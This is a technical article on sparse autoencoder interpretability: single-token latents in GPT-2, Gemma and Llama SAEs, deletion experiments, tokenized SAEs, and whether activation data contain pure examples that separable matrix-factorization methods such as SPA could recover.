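*Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs* (2024) found about 50 latents that represent position, almost entirely separate from the latents that respond to tokens. Most cover a range of positions, but the first few positions have latents of their own, sometimes several each. A given token typically activates some token latents strongly and others weakly, along with position latents at lower strength. Every position activates at least one position latent, so an input that also activates a token latent has at least two active latents and can only be approximately pure.

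GPT-2's first layer is unusual because an analyst can check every possible input to it. The SAE's training texts were 128 tokens long, so there are 50,257 tokens × 128 positions, or about 6.4 million possible activation vectors. *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs* generated all of them to find the position latents. An analyst could use the same data to count the active latents and calculate the purity score for every input, but nobody seems to have published those figures.

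The check would be reliable only within those 128 positions. Later positions have position vectors that were absent from the SAE's training data, and latents begin to fire on the wrong tokens there. For example, a latent for arrows such as "->" also fires on "leep". A token's embedding is the same at every position, so the extra latents are errors in the estimated code.

### How Cho and colleagues identify single-token latents

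Cho and colleagues conducted the largest study of single-token latents, analysing 3.9 million latents from SAEs for six language models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They group the SAEs into three families: Gemma Scope and Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2; Llama Scope; and BatchTopK SAEs from the research community. An earlier workshop paper, *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, covered 3.5 million latents in five models.

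Their main method uses the 20 tokens that activate a latent most. If v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activations, the gap ratio is

(v₁ − v₂) / v₁

A single-token latent must have a gap ratio of at least 0.3 and a "lexical purity" of at least 0.6, which means one word and its variants fill at least 12 of the 20 places. The top token must also be a complete word.

In GPT-2 Small, 364 latents meet these criteria, and 331 of them, or 91 percent, are in layer 0. Cho and colleagues report a prevalence of 1.48 percent for GPT-2 Small, 0.47 percent for Gemma-2-2B and 0.14 percent for Gemma-2-9B. They calculated the GPT-2 figure by dividing the count from all 12 layers by the number of latents in one layer. The 364 latents are 0.12 percent of the 294,912 latents in all 12 layers, and the 331 in layer 0 are 1.35 percent of the latents in that layer.

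Without the complete-word rule, the count for GPT-2 rises from 364 to 4,227. This higher count is more relevant to purity, because a word fragment could be as pure an example as a whole word. But even if each of these latents represented a different token, they would cover less than 9 percent of the vocabulary, and separability would require all of it.

The gap criterion may exclude some of the best candidates. In GPT-2's layer 0, a token has nearly the same activation vector wherever it occurs. An ideal single-token latent would therefore activate almost equally on every occurrence of its token, and if its top 20 included several of them, its gap ratio would be close to zero.

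### What else is active on the token?

Lexical purity measures selectivity, so it does not show whether other latents fire on the same token, but examples from Cho and colleagues suggest that they do. A latent for "follow" has a perfect lexical purity of 1.00, and its top tokens include "follows", "followed" and "following", which each have a different embedding in GPT-2. If this were the only active latent, the SAE would reconstruct all of them as points on one line from b, and their differences in direction would end up in the error. The SAE needs at least one more latent to represent the tense of "followed". A latent for "Parks" covers an even wider range of words, including "parking" and "Recreation" among its top tokens.

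Single-token latents almost never fire together. Cho and colleagues report a Jaccard index below 0.001 for any two of them, meaning that fewer than one in a thousand of the tokens that activate either latent activate both. This is almost guaranteed, since a latent for "triangle" and one for "Manhattan" respond to different words. Layer 0 of GPT-2 also has 24,245 other latents, compared with 331 single-token ones, and the index does not measure whether any of those others fire on "triangle".

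The angle between a latent's atom and a token's embedding gives a rough limit on purity. In GPT-2, the atom of a single-token latent has an average cosine of 0.67 with the embedding of its top token, compared with 0.39 for other latents. An atom with a cosine of 0.67 to a vector can account for at most 0.67², or 45 percent, of that vector's squared length. The rest of the embedding must come from the offset b, other latents or the error. Embeddings have a large component in common, so the offset could account for much of the rest. The limit for the centred embedding may therefore be higher.

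The atoms of single-token latents also resemble one another more than other atoms do, with an average cosine of 0.103 compared with 0.022. This means that about a tenth of each atom's squared length lies along a direction they share. That shared direction could be a feature common to many words, which their atoms have absorbed, so an input with only one active latent could still represent two features.

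### Counts depend on the detector

Cho and colleagues also select latents using token embeddings instead of activations. They compare a latent's atom with every token embedding in the model and compute the gap ratio from the two highest cosines. They select latents whose gap ratio is in the top 1 percent for their layer and whose highest cosine is above 0.2. This method finds atoms that point towards one token, but doesn't test whether the latent fires only on that token. For Llama Scope, they confirmed that all 2,872 selected latents fired on the expected token at least once in 4,096 texts, which is a weaker condition than firing only on that token.

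The method can select at most 1 percent of a layer's latents, which makes its counts hard to compare. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, between 0.92 and 0.99 percent of latents are single-token in most of the SAE designs in the study. Cho and colleagues conclude that the activation function makes little difference there, but the 1 percent limit could also explain why the figures are so similar.

The apparent difference between SAE families shrinks when the method changes. By the activation criteria, single-token latents are 46 times as common in Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma-2-9B as in Llama Scope's SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. Cho and colleagues attribute the near-absence in Llama Scope to its developers' decision to train the SAEs with TopK and then convert them to a threshold, which changed the distribution of activations. The second method selects 0.55 percent of latents for Gemma-2-9B (3,759) and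 0.27 percent for Llama-3.1-8B (2,872), only a twofold difference.

The decline with model size is uncertain for a similar reason. Cho and colleagues report that the share in layer 0 falls from 0.50 percent in Gemma-2-2B to 0.01 percent in Gemma-2-9B. The second method gives similar counts for the two models, 82 of the 16,384 latents in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B and 76 of 16,384 in Gemma-2-9B. Since 82 of 16,384 is 0.50 percent, the reported decline may compare counts from two different methods.

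"Layer 0" also means different things in different SAE families. Bloom's layer 0 SAE takes GPT-2's embeddings as input, before any attention. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) notes that its Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs take each layer's output as input, so their layer 0 comes after the model has applied attention once. The closest match in GPT-2 is Bloom's layer 1, which has only 17 single-token latents under the activation criteria, compared with 331 in layer 0. Other latents change between these layers too. In GPT-2, 87 percent of layer 0 latents have no close match in layer 1, compared with 16 percent between layers 1 and 2. These changes would be expected if the first layer mixes context into a representation of the token.

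### Deleting a single-token latent

Cho and colleagues ran deletion experiments that test purity indirectly. Wherever a latent was active, they subtracted its contribution (its strength times its atom) from the activation vector and let the model continue. They then measured the change in the logit (the model's output score) for the latent's token. As controls, they deleted other latents with similar average activations.

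In 178 of 208 layers, deleting single-token latents lowered the token's logit significantly more than deleting the controls. Many of the effects were small, with a median change of −0.0024 for Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope and −0.37 for Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope. Deleting latents in late layers changed the output most, while deleting them in early layers disrupted the following layers more.

Some of the effect comes from the atom's direction. Subtracting almost any vector that points towards a token's embedding could lower that token's logit, so Cho and colleagues also compared single-token latents with the other latents whose atoms had the most similar directions. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the average logit change was −1.91 for single-token latents and −1.32 for these controls. Single-token latents had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine layers compared, although the controls'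 atoms were usually less well aligned with the token.

A lower logit shows that the latent contributes to the output, but not that it is the token's only active latent. A better test of purity is whether the token can still be identified after the latent is deleted. If the token were a pure example, only the offset and the error would remain, and the token should be hard to identify. Cho and colleagues applied the model's final output step directly to the altered activation vector and ranked all tokens by score. They counted the token as recovered if its rank was at most about twice its original rank.

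| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop in the logit | Latents whose token was recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Bloom | 1 of 1 | 27% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
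| DeepSeek-R1 | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

In every case except GPT-2, most tokens were still about as readable as before, so something other than the deleted latent must also carry information about them. That could be other latents or the SAE's error, which the procedure leaves in place. The measure is also lenient for tokens that ranked poorly to begin with, since a fall from 1,000th to 2,000th place still counts as recovery. The GPT-2 result is the only one in the table that fits approximate purity, and it covers a single layer.

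The Llama Scope results in the table come from Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1, so comparing them with the other families changes the language model as well as the SAE. But Cho and colleagues say the contrast appears on the same base model. Comparisons within one model are more informative. On Gemma-2-2B, recovery is about the same under Gemma Scope and BatchTopK, but on Gemma-3-1B it is 91 percent under one and 68 percent under the other.

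The difference between the two families can be even larger for individual tokens. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, deleting the latent for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the token's logit by 0.38 under Gemma Scope and by 2.72 under BatchTopK. For tokens from code and mathematics, the two families agreed 93 percent of the time on roughly how many later layers a deletion disrupted, but for function words they agreed only 29 percent of the time.

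The SAE's settings also affect the result. At layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, the average change in the logit was −0.152 when a TopK SAE kept 25 latents per token, but −0.036 when it kept 100. When fewer latents represent a token, each accounts for more of it, which is another way a low L0 can make a token look purer. SAEs with individual thresholds did not show this trend.

### One token after a start marker

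After the first attention step, an activation can contain information from all earlier tokens. The simplest way to limit this is to give the model only the usual start token and one other token. The start token is the same every time, and it takes the first position, where massive activations usually occur. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) did this for every token in GPT-2's vocabulary and recorded which latents fired.

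In Bloom's SAE for layer 8, 76 percent of latents responded to at least one token presented alone. For 66 percent of these, at least one of the tokens matched what activated the latent in ordinary text, and for 39 percent the top token matched. Responding to a token presented alone is a much weaker condition than firing only on that token, and many of these latents respond to groups of related words.

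Wider SAEs have more specific latents. In the smallest SAEs that Dooms and Wilhelm compared, latents that responded strongly to one token usually responded strongly to many. In medium-sized SAEs, latents responded to small groups of tokens, and in the largest they often responded to individual tokens. Cho and colleagues found a similar trend in GPT-2, where the share of single-token latents rose from 0.8 to 1.48 percent as SAEs became eight times wider. This fits the tendency of very wide SAEs to give each data point its own latent.

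These figures count how many tokens activate each latent, but purity depends on how many latents each token activates. Dooms and Wilhelm report that common tokens activate a small, well-defined set of latents, and that more frequent tokens activate fewer. The SAE also reconstructs frequent tokens more accurately. A common word after a start marker is therefore one of the better approximations to a pure example in a later layer, but it still activates several latents.

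### A separate vector for each token

Dooms and Wilhelm propose adding a table to the SAE with one learned vector W_t for each vocabulary item. The reconstruction becomes

x̂ = b + W_t + Dz

where t is the current token. The vector W_t starts out as a scaled copy of the activation for that token alone after a start marker, and training then adjusts it. The table supplies most of what depends only on the token, so the latents can represent the rest. In these tokenized SAEs, fewer than 5 percent of latents responded to any lone token.

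The table replaces the constant offset b with a different offset for each token. If W_t matched the lone-token activation exactly, an input containing only the marker and that token would need no active latents, so it would change from an approximate example of token identity to an empty example.

The change also helps other features slightly. Tokenized SAEs reach the same reconstruction error with about 25 percent fewer active latents. If the number of active latents fell from 30 to about 22 and features were independent, the chance of a pure occurrence would rise from about 10⁻¹³ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A billion occurrences of a feature would still probably include no pure ones.

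Token identity is hard to avoid in activations from ordinary text. A longer post by the same authors, also titled *Tokenized SAEs*, compares activations at the end of 128-token texts with those of every lone token. In all the models and layers tested, including late layers of Gemma 2B, the closest lone-token activation was that of the text's own last token more than 20 percent of the time, out of tens or hundreds of thousands of candidates. The trained table vectors did better, and in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2 the nearest one identified the last token 88 to 98 percent of the time.

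If almost every activation contains its token's identity, almost no activation is a pure example of anything else. The table removes this obstacle only if the token can be separated from its context. A reply to a comment on the longer post describes earlier SAEs in which token directions were also removed from the encoder's input. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge would normally fire on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" in that phrase, but without the token directions, such latents tended not to fire directly. The model's representation of the bridge evidently overlaps with its representation of the words.

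### Token statistics or learned computation?

Dooms and Wilhelm attribute most token latents to the statistics of the SAE's training data. In OpenWebText, the collection of web pages they studied, about 2,000 short sequences are more than a million times as common as an arbitrary one. An SAE trained to minimise average error reduces that error most by reconstructing these sequences accurately, which explains why the error is lower for common tokens.

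Synthetic data show the same bias. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) built activations from 3,200 known features that varied widely in frequency, with about 20 active at a time. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent, although the reconstructions explained 71 percent of the variance.

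Token frequency only partly explains which tokens get single-token latents. In GPT-2's layer 0, 66.5 percent of these latents are for tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, and only 5.7 percent are for the top 1,000. Cho and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that SAEs allocate single-token latents in proportion to token frequency. They suggest that the most common words, such as "the", depend more on context, and that very rare words have to share latents.

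Heap and colleagues tested whether single-token latents need any learned computation. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, and others had random ones. In a control, they used the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

A language model wrote explanations of the latents and then used them to predict where each latent would fire. In the larger models, the explanations worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones, but they were close to useless for the control. Latents in a random network are therefore readable because each token has the same embedding every time, which is enough for an SAE to learn to recognise the token.

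Trained and random models had different kinds of latents, though. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, so simple single-token latents became less common in deeper layers. In random models the spread was generally smaller and did not grow, so these latents were common at all depths.

This makes single-token latents poor evidence that a network has learned anything, but it doesn't make token identity less real as a feature. A network with random embeddings may even contain the purest examples of tokens. Its embeddings are independent noise, so "follow" and "followed" are similar only by chance, and no token is made up of smaller features. Training gives related words similar vectors and adds context, and both make a token less likely to be a pure example of its own identity.

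We can't confirm this directly from Heap and colleagues' SAEs, because nearly all of them kept exactly 32 latents active on every token. Training an SAE with a variable number of active latents on a random network could show whether tokens there activate fewer.

### By layer, model and SAE family

Activations at the start of GPT-2 Small come closest to purity. With 12 active latents, the strongest would need to be about 15 times as strong as each of the others to reach a purity score of 0.95. That may happen for some tokens, because single-token latents reach higher activations than others and position latents are comparatively weak. In Bloom's later SAEs for GPT-2, the average number of active latents rises to 15 in layer 1 and 65 in layer 8.

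Gemma's activations are less pure from the first available layer. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that SAEs with 16,000 latents on a 42-layer Gemma model average 35 active latents in layer 0 and 69 in layer 1. For an activation with 35 active latents to count as pure, the strongest would have to be about 25 times as strong as each of the others. The standard Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B average between 59 and 141 active latents, depending on the layer. Llama Scope's single-token latents are the least promising, because the token almost always remains readable without them.

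Latents that depend heavily on particular tokens are still common deep inside larger models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* ranked latents by their association with reasoning and found that 30 to 78 percent of the top latents were highly token-dependent, depending on the model, layer and dataset. The highest average was at layer 27 of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. These latents meet a much looser standard than those of Cho and colleagues. The texts that activate them also contain reasoning, subject matter and style that a model of this size would represent.

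Even the GPT-2 result does little to help an analyst recover unknown features, because the inputs closest to pure are examples of token identity, which the analyst already knows from the text.

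## What would recovery from pure examples require of activation data?

Recovering a network's features would require more than pure examples. The codes would have to be non-negative, the offset known, and the noise small. Every atom would have to be an extreme ray, and none could be close to redundant. No unusual input could lie further out than the pure ones. An SAE can enforce non-negative codes, but activations probably fail most of the other requirements, some of them because of superposition.

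### Picking out extreme points

Most of the requirements come from how algorithms find pure examples. The successive projection algorithm (SPA) repeatedly picks the longest data vector as an atom, then removes the component along that vector from every data vector. Gillis proves that SPA finds every atom if there is no noise, each atom occurs alone at strength 1, the atoms are linearly independent, and the strengths on each input add up to at most 1. Under these conditions, a mixture is always shorter than the longest atom in it, so the longest data vector must be a pure example. Removing its direction leaves the same kind of problem with one fewer atom.

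The algorithm needs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations to find 768 atoms in a billion vectors of 768 entries, far fewer than training a language model takes. The difficulty is in meeting the conditions the algorithm places on the activation data.

### Non-negative codes and total strength

Mixtures of atoms fill a cone only if the code's coefficients are nonnegative, and an SAE's ReLU guarantees this. The data and atoms may still contain negative numbers. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* that many uniqueness results and algorithms still apply in that case.

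Negative entries cause trouble when the analyst scales the data for SPA. SPA requires the strengths on each input to add up to at most 1, but feature strengths have no such limit. Two perpendicular unit-length atoms at strength 1 add up to a vector of length 1.41, so SPA would pick this mixture before either pure example. With non-negative data, the standard remedy is to divide each vector by the sum of its entries. If the entries of each atom add up to 1, the entries of a data vector add up to the total strength of its code, so the division turns strengths into shares of that total.

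When entries have mixed signs, their sum does not give the total strength. For example, the perpendicular atoms (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) at strengths 1 and 7 produce the vector (5, −5). Its entries add up to 0, although the total strength is 8.

Dividing each vector by its length is always possible, but it puts all the data on a sphere. Every data point is then a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex set containing the data, so mixtures would look just as extreme as pure examples.

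Another option is to find a direction w such that w · x is positive for every data vector x. Dividing each vector x by w · x places the data on a flat slice through the cone, and the extreme rays become the corners of that slice. This works only if such a direction exists, which depends on the offset and the atoms.

### A known offset

Subtracting an offset from the data is harmless when the strengths on each input are shares that add up to 1, because it only subtracts the same vector from every atom. The method in *Dual Simplex Volume Maximization for Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (Abdolali, Barbarino and Gillis, 2024) begins this way, by subtracting a fixed vector, such as the mean. Feature strengths do not add up to 1, so in activation data the offset b is the tip of the cone, and a wrong choice of b moves the tip.

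The correct tip of the cone is the activation vector of an input with no active features, not the mean of the data. Subtracting the mean makes the data vectors sum to zero, so the negative of each vector equals the sum of the others. The cone therefore contains the negative of every data vector, which makes it the whole subspace that the data span. Such a cone has no extreme rays, however many pure examples the data contain.

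The geometric median, which is the best offset for Dorrell's idealised SAE, has the same flaw, because the unit vectors from it to the data points sum to zero unless it coincides with a data point. So neither of the two natural centres for training an SAE can be used in a search for extreme rays.

Keeping the offset in the data creates a different problem. Suppose two perpendicular features vary independently between strengths 0 and 1. The data then fill a square with corners b, b + D₁, b + D₂ and b + D₁ + D₂. Only b + D₁ and b + D₂ are pure examples, since b is the empty input and b + D₁ + D₂ is a mixture.

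If the data included an empty input, the analyst could use it as the tip. But no real token is an obvious candidate, because signals such as a token's position are present on practically every token, and the first token of a text, which has no context, often has massive activations.

### Pure examples that are not extreme

Even with the right offset and a pure example of every feature, the pure examples may not lie on extreme rays. The simplest cause is a pair of opposite atoms. For example, the nonnegative combinations of the atoms (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) fill the upper half of the plane. A pure example of the third feature, (0, 1), is also the sum of two possible mixtures, (1, ½) and (−1, ½). Any vector in a cone that contains a whole line can be split in a similar way, so one exactly opposite pair in the dictionary removes every extreme ray, including those of unrelated features.

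Most of the densest SAE latents come in antipodal pairs. The atoms in these pairs are not exactly opposite, so extreme rays could still exist in principle. But two atoms 175 degrees apart are only 5 degrees short of exactly opposite, and modest noise could eliminate that margin.

The same failure can happen without any opposite atoms. Take three unit atoms in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

D₁ = (0, 1), D₂ = (−0.87, −0.5), D₃ = (0.87, −0.5)

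The three feature directions add up to zero, and their cone is the whole plane. If each feature is either absent or active at strength 1, the eight possible codes produce only seven different activation vectors, because having all three features active gives the same zero vector as having none active.

| Active features | Activation vector | Length |
|---|---|---|
| None, or all three | (0, 0) | 0 |
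| 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (−0.87, −0.5) | 1 |
| 3 | (0.87, −0.5) | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (−0.87, 0.5) | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | (0.87, 0.5) | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, −1) | 1 |

The sum of any two atoms is the negative of the third, so it also has length 1. The six non-zero vectors are the corners of a regular hexagon, with pure examples and mixtures alternating. SPA could pick any corner first. Projecting out two picks would reduce every data vector to zero, so SPA would return two vectors instead of three, and one or both could be mixtures.

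A better search for extreme points would not help, because the dictionary −D₁, −D₂, −D₃ produces the same seven vectors. Under that dictionary, the vectors that were pure examples are mixtures, and vice versa. The analyst could tell which dictionary is right only from how often the vectors occur. If each feature is independently active on 5 percent of inputs, inputs with one active feature are 19 times as common as inputs with two. But this argument relies on sparsity, not on pure examples being extreme.

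The same three atoms would be recoverable if their strengths on each input added up to 1 instead of having a total that is free to vary, because the data would then lie in a triangle with the atoms at its corners. Abdolali and colleagues mention a triangle around the origin as a case their assumptions allow.

### Wendel's theorem

For random directions, Wendel's theorem gives the exact probability that a dictionary's cone is not the whole space. *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) states it in this form for K directions in d dimensions:

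P = 2^−(K−1) × Σ C(K−1, i), summed over i from 0 to d−1

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. P is also the chance of getting at most d − 1 heads in K − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For three directions in a plane, P is 3/4, so the three-atom example is one of the less common cases.

P is exactly one half when K = 2d, the threshold that *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) gives for symmetric distributions. P falls very quickly as K increases further. With 768 dimensions, it is 0.5 for 1,536 directions, about 3 in 100,000 for 1,700, and about 2 × 10⁻³⁷⁷ for 4,096, which would be a small SAE.

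When the atoms' cone is the whole space, having a pure example of every feature guarantees that the data's cone is also the whole space, because the data contain every atom's direction. The data's cone therefore has no extreme rays that could identify the atoms.

The theorem holds even if the directions are spread unevenly. *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (2026) proves a version for fixed vectors. When the signs of K vectors are flipped in all 2^K possible ways, some sign patterns leave every vector on one side of some plane through the origin. The number of such patterns is the same for any K vectors in general position. The random version therefore needs only general position and independent signs, with each atom equally likely to point either way.

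Real dictionaries violate the assumption about signs. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the large majority of the SAE's 24,576 atoms have an average cosine of 0.022 with one another, which means that they have an average component of about √0.022, or 0.15, along a shared direction. In 768 dimensions, random variation in that component would be only about 0.036, so an atom would have to fall about four standard deviations below the average for its component to be negative. If the variation were normal, fewer than one of the 24,576 atoms would do so.

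A slight shared tilt could therefore keep almost the whole dictionary on one side, whereas Wendel's theorem predicts that this is practically impossible. But every atom must be on the same side, and a single pair of opposite atoms rules that out. An analyst could check any published SAE by testing whether some direction w has a positive dot product with every atom. This is a linear programme with 768 unknowns that a computer can easily solve, but nobody seems to have published the answer.

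### A well-conditioned dictionary

Extreme atoms are still hard to find if they are nearly redundant. The condition number of D, κ = σ_max/σ_min, measures this redundancy. The largest singular value, σ_max, is the most that D can stretch a code of length 1, and the smallest, σ_min, is the least. For two unit atoms with cosine c, κ² = (1 + c)/(1 − c), so κ² is 1 for perpendicular atoms and 19 for atoms with a cosine of 0.9.

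In Gillis's survey, the noise guarantee for SPA applies if every error vector has length at most ε and, up to a constant factor,

ε ≤ σ_min / (√K κ²)

SPA then finds each atom to within a distance proportional to εκ². If the cosine between two atoms is 0.9, the error can be 19 times as large as if they were perpendicular. *On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm* (Barbarino and Gillis, 2024) proves that the existing error bounds are tight for three or more atoms, so a better proof could not remove this sensitivity in general.

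The guarantee is vacuous under superposition, where the number of atoms K exceeds the dimension d. A dictionary with d rows has at most d non-zero singular values, so σ_min is zero. The condition then allows no noise, and κ is infinite. SPA fails even on noiseless data, because each pick removes one dimension and it can therefore make at most d picks. With 768 dimensions and 4,096 atoms, it would miss at least 3,328 atoms.

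Some versions of SPA can handle one more atom than there are dimensions. *Improved Algorithm and Bounds for Successive Projection* (2024) requires only that d be at least K − 1. Barbarino and Gillis propose a variant that shifts the data and then lifts them into a higher dimension to improve the conditioning. Adding a constant coordinate in this way would make the three atoms at 120 degrees linearly independent, but it can't do the same when there are thousands more atoms than dimensions.

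### Small noise

Activations are probably too noisy even for a dictionary with no more atoms than dimensions. The guarantee in *Improved Algorithm and Bounds for Successive Projection* depends on a number β, which is the larger of two distances:

- the distance from the atoms' simplex (the set of all their weighted averages) to the data point furthest outside it
- the distance from an atom to its nearest pure example, for the atom where this is largest.

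For perpendicular unit atoms, the theorem requires β to be at most 1/450, or about 0.2 percent of an atom's length. This is a sufficient condition, and SPA may tolerate far more noise in practice. But the reconstruction error in the Gemma Scope SAE with statistics on Neuronpedia is much larger, at about 38 percent of the length of the average activation vector. Some of that error is structure that a better dictionary would capture, so the true noise may be smaller.

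The same limit can be expressed as a purity score. If the atoms are perpendicular, an input with score s lies √(1 − s) times its own length from its atom's ray. A score of 0.95 would be exceptional given how many features are usually active, but it still puts the input 22 percent of its length from the ray. To get within 0.2 percent, an input would need a score above 0.99999.

Noise also pushes nearly all sparse inputs out of the cone. Suppose there are 768 perpendicular atoms in 768 dimensions and an input has 40 active features. The other 728 strengths are zero, and random noise is equally likely to push each of them above or below zero. The chance that none becomes negative is 2⁻⁷²⁸, or about 10⁻²¹⁹. A usable method must therefore tolerate points slightly outside the cone and still detect the pure examples at its edges.

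### Methods that allow more features than dimensions

SPA requires the atoms to be linearly independent, but separability does not. For example, suppose four atoms in three dimensions point along (1, 0, 1), (−1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, −1, 1). Their cone is a pyramid with a square cross-section, and one atom lies along each of its four edges. SPA stops after three atoms, but the data would still determine all four if each occurred alone.

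Gillis describes a linear programming method that can handle such cases. It tries to find a small set of data vectors that can rebuild all the others with non-negative weights. Its guarantee depends on α, the smallest distance from any atom to the cone of the remaining atoms, and not on the singular values. The guarantee holds for noise up to a constant times α²/K. However, the method requires rescaled data and has n² unknowns for n data vectors, so a million activation vectors would mean a trillion unknowns.

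Other methods change SPA's projection step to allow only non-negative weights when subtracting the atoms already found. *Successive Nonnegative Projection Algorithm for Robust Nonnegative Blind Source Separation* (2013) introduces one of them, and XRAY is a similar algorithm. In the pyramid, the fourth atom is not a non-negative mixture of the first three, so part of it remains after the first three are subtracted, and these methods can still find it.

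All these methods require each atom to lie outside the cone of the others. They can work when the atoms are linearly dependent, but not when the atoms' cone fills the space. With 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, practically every atom is a non-negative combination of the others, so α is zero.

*Sparse Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2020) relaxes this requirement by limiting how many atoms each input may use. In its example, a fourth atom lies inside a triangle formed by three others, so it is a mixture of all three but not of any two. Limiting each input to two active atoms therefore makes the fourth identifiable. This idea suits activations well because, if every set of 768 atoms is linearly independent, no atom is an exact mixture of fewer than 768 others, and an SAE usually activates far fewer than that on one input.

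This sparse version of the problem is NP-complete, unlike the ordinary separable version. The proposed algorithm is proven correct only for noiseless data, and the data must still contain a pure example of every atom.

Abdolali and colleagues describe greedy facet-based polytope identification, a method that handles rank-deficient dictionaries and outliers. It requires enough data points on each flat face of the shape that encloses the data. The points on a face are inputs that lack a given feature, not inputs that contain only that feature, so this requirement is one of the weaker conditions.

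### No stray extreme points

SPA selects the longest vector, so a single outlier can become an atom. The number β also depends on a single data point, the one furthest outside the simplex, so one bad vector in a billion is enough to void the guarantee.

Activation data contain obvious outliers, such as the massive activations of first tokens. These would be among SPA's first picks, and projecting out one would not completely remove the others. If a second spike vector has length 1,000 and a cosine of 0.999 with the first, the projection leaves a remainder of length 45, which could still be long enough for SPA to pick it over ordinary activations. The analyst can exclude first tokens, but other outliers are harder to recognise. For example, unusual questions were overrepresented among the top examples of BERT's neurons, and not mainly because their vectors were long.

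Discarding all outliers would risk losing rare features. A feature that is active on one token in a million may have only one pure example in the dataset, and that example could look like an outlier. Methods that require several similar examples in order to exclude stray points would miss such features.

| Requirement | What happens without it | Do activations meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative codes | Mixtures no longer fill a cone | Yes, by construction in an SAE, but signed quantities then need opposite atoms |
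| A known offset | The cone has the wrong tip | No: the mean and the geometric median both remove the extreme rays |
| One pure example per feature | The data do not contain the atom's direction | Very unlikely with realistic numbers of active features |
| Atoms that are extreme | Pure examples look like mixtures | Unlikely: one exactly opposite pair is enough to prevent it, but nobody seems to have tested a real dictionary |
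| A well-conditioned dictionary | Small errors in the data become large errors in the atoms | No, if there are more features than dimensions |
| Small noise | Noisy mixtures stick out beyond pure examples | Probably not: SAE errors are far above the level that the theory covers |
| No stray extreme points | The algorithm returns outliers as atoms | Not without filtering, which may also remove pure examples |

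### Building a dictionary from the data

SAEs whose atoms are averages of real activations offer an indirect test of separability. If every feature had a pure example, this restriction should not make reconstruction worse, because the dictionary could still include every true atom up to scale.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) developed such a method for vision models. Each atom is a weighted average of data vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, so it lies in the data's convex hull. Using all the data would take too much computation, and finding the hull's corners is infeasible in so many dimensions, so they used weighted averages of 32,000 k-means cluster centres.

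A relaxation parameter δ sets how far each atom may move away from the hull of these centres. Reconstruction was worse than in an ordinary TopK SAE when δ was zero, but nearly as good when δ was large enough. On DINOv2, the relaxed version explained 89.3 percent of the variance and the TopK SAE 89.5 percent. The difference was larger between two older methods. Semi-NMF, which lets atoms point anywhere, explained 67.4 percent, while convex NMF, which restricts them to averages of the data, explained 55.5 percent.

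These losses are weak evidence against pure examples, because a cluster centre is an average rather than an extreme point. DINOv2 produced about 250 million activation vectors from the training images, so each centre averages nearly 8,000 of them. A handful of pure examples would barely change such an average, so the restricted dictionary could not use them.

A good reconstruction would not be evidence for pure examples either. If the data are centred, their hull surrounds the origin and so contains a short vector in every direction. Restricting atoms to the hull then limits only their lengths, and the SAE can compensate with larger strengths.

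A more direct clue comes from Fel and colleagues, who found the activation vector with the highest cosine to each atom. These cosines averaged only 0.45 for a TopK SAE with 2,000 atoms on DINOv2. An atom with that cosine accounts for about 20 percent of the squared length of its best match, whereas a pure example would give a cosine close to 1. This is perhaps the closest thing to a published test of separability, and the typical atom fails it. But the SAE was allowed about 200 active latents per input, an offset left in the data could have lowered the cosines, and some atoms may have excellent matches despite the low average.

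The relaxed archetypal SAE averaged 0.94, but its atoms are designed to resemble activations, so an atom built from mixed inputs will match mixed inputs.

Another of their experiments shows that this kind of dictionary can succeed without pure examples. They made collages of four different objects, so no object appeared alone, then passed the collages through vision models and trained SAEs with one latent per type of object. The best latent of an archetypal SAE indicated whether an object was present with about 95 percent accuracy, compared with 80 to 83 percent for other SAEs. The success of archetypal SAEs on real images therefore doesn't show that those images contain pure examples.

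### Are archetypal SAEs more stable?

Stability across training runs could also be a sign of pure examples. If the data contained a clear extreme ray for every feature, independent runs should find the same atoms. Fel and colleagues matched atoms from different runs and found an average cosine similarity of 0.93 for relaxed archetypal SAEs, compared with 0.54 for TopK SAEs.

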